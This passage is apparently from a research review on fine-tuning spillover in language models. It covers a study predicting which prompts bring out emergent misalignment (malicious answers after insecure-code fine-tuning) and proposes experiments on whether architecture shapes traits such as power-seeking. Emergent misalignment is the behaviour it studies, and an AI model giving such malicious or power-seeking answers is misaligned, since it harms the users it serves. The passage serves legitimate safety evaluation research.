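Part of the agreement may come from general effects of fine-tuning rather than from links between traits. Predicting that a trait will change by its average amount, whatever the fine-tuning is for, already gives a correlation of 0.58. For Qwen3.5-9B, these average changes were strongly in the direction of the base model (a correlation of 0.88 across traits), as if almost any fine-tuning partly undid the assistant training. If other models also have traits that shift under any fine-tuning, their results will correlate even if the specific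 links between traits differ.

Two comparisons in the study hold the architecture fixed, and both show large effects from other causes. Example answers in the prompt predicted fine-tuning spillover with a correlation of 0.67 in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, but only 0.16 in the assistant version. The examples also failed to bring out six of the 24 traits in the assistant version, compared with two in the base version. In an earlier experiment, the researchers fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary answers written by three other models. The copies tended to shift towards the propensities of the model that wrote their answers. The correlation was 0.90 for Qwen3-8B and 0.71 for GPT-4.1-mini, but 0.38 for a Nemotron model, a correlation no better than chance.

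These results come from one run per combination of trait, method and model, so they don't show how much outcomes vary between seeds. Hunter and colleagues recommend repeating safety evaluations after any fine-tuning, even for a harmless purpose.

### Which prompts bring out emergent misalignment?

Emergent misalignment is an extreme form of spillover. Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, looked for a way to predict which prompts bring out such answers.

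They ran the original model, before the harmful fine-tuning, on the fine-tuning prompts and averaged its internal vectors to get a central point μ. For a new prompt *p* with internal vector *h*(*p*), the distance from the fine-tuning data is

$$d(p) = 1 - \cos\big(h(p), \mu\big)$$

The researchers then fine-tuned the models and had a language model rate how evil their answers to 822 prompts were. Prompts closer to the fine-tuning data got more evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07.

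This forecast is useful because the distance depends only on the original model and the training data. But the −0.73 overstates how well the method works for a single prompt. Li and colleagues first averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, which removes much of the noise. They also report the layer with the strongest correlation, although the relationship held at many other layers. The ratings are rough, with a correlation of 0.60 between the language model's scores and people's. In the bad-advice datasets, open-ended prompts were also closer to the fine-tuning data, so open-endedness might explain part of the effect there, though it doesn't seem to for insecure code.

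Presenting the same training material as code instead of advice roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers. This fits the idea that misalignment spreads to prompts similar to the training data, since ordinary evaluation questions look more like requests for advice than like code.

Distance stopped working when the researchers changed a prompt's wording but not its meaning. Adding random tokens to the end of a question could change how evil the answers were by a large amount, and so could paraphrasing it. Distance predicted almost none of this, with correlations between −0.23 and 0.07. Li and colleagues did better by fitting a direction *v* in the space of internal vectors and predicting from

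$$\big(h(p) - \mu\big)^\top v$$

With the internal vectors averaged over the response, the correlations were 0.33 to 0.75. However, fitting *v* requires ratings of the fine-tuned model's answers, so the method can't forecast a model's behaviour before fine-tuning. It can help an evaluator choose further tests for a model that already exists.

The study includes different architectures, though it wasn't designed to compare them. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the correlation with distance on a broader set of prompts was −0.86 for the hybrid Qwen3.5-27B, compared with −0.84 (Gemma 3), −0.65 (Olmo 3.1) and −0.64 (Qwen2.5-Coder) for three transformers. The hybrid's correlation is closer to Gemma's than Gemma's is to those of the other transformers. This suggests the relationship isn't limited to one family, but the four models also differ in their pretraining data and assistant training.

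### An experiment that would isolate the architecture

None of the studies described here trains different architectures on the same data and then compares their goals or propensities. A first test could use Brown and Young's maze, which would take little compute. Researchers could repeat the 108 training histories with a transformer that reads the image in patches, using several seeds for each history, and estimate a separate matrix *S* for each architecture. If the matrices differed by more than the variation between seeds, the architecture would be affecting which goals the agents learn.

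For language models, Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid are nearly a matched pair. Researchers could give both the same assistant training and then repeat the 24-trait study on them. But this would compare only one pretraining run per architecture, and repeating the fine-tuning with new seeds wouldn't show how much pretraining runs of the same design differ. The experiment therefore also needs smaller models that researchers can pretrain many times.

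The number of runs could be large. Suppose that the two architectures differ by 0.3 standard deviations on power-seeking and that runs of the same architecture vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the same scale. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.5^2}{0.3^2} \approx 44$$

runs per architecture, and more if they tested 24 traits at once. Averages wouldn't be enough either, because runs might split into two groups that behave in opposite ways.

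The tests should also distinguish memory failures from dispositions. Short prompts that contain all the relevant information would give both architectures the same chance to act well. If a difference appeared only when the instruction was 50,000 tokens back, the likely cause would be a failure to retrieve it. Researchers would also need to tune the training settings separately for each architecture, since settings developed for transformers may work poorly for a hybrid.

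Finally, the researchers should write down their forecasts before training the models. Copying the results of other models fine-tuned on the same data already gives a correlation of 0.71, so an architectural forecast is useful to an evaluator only if it improves on that.
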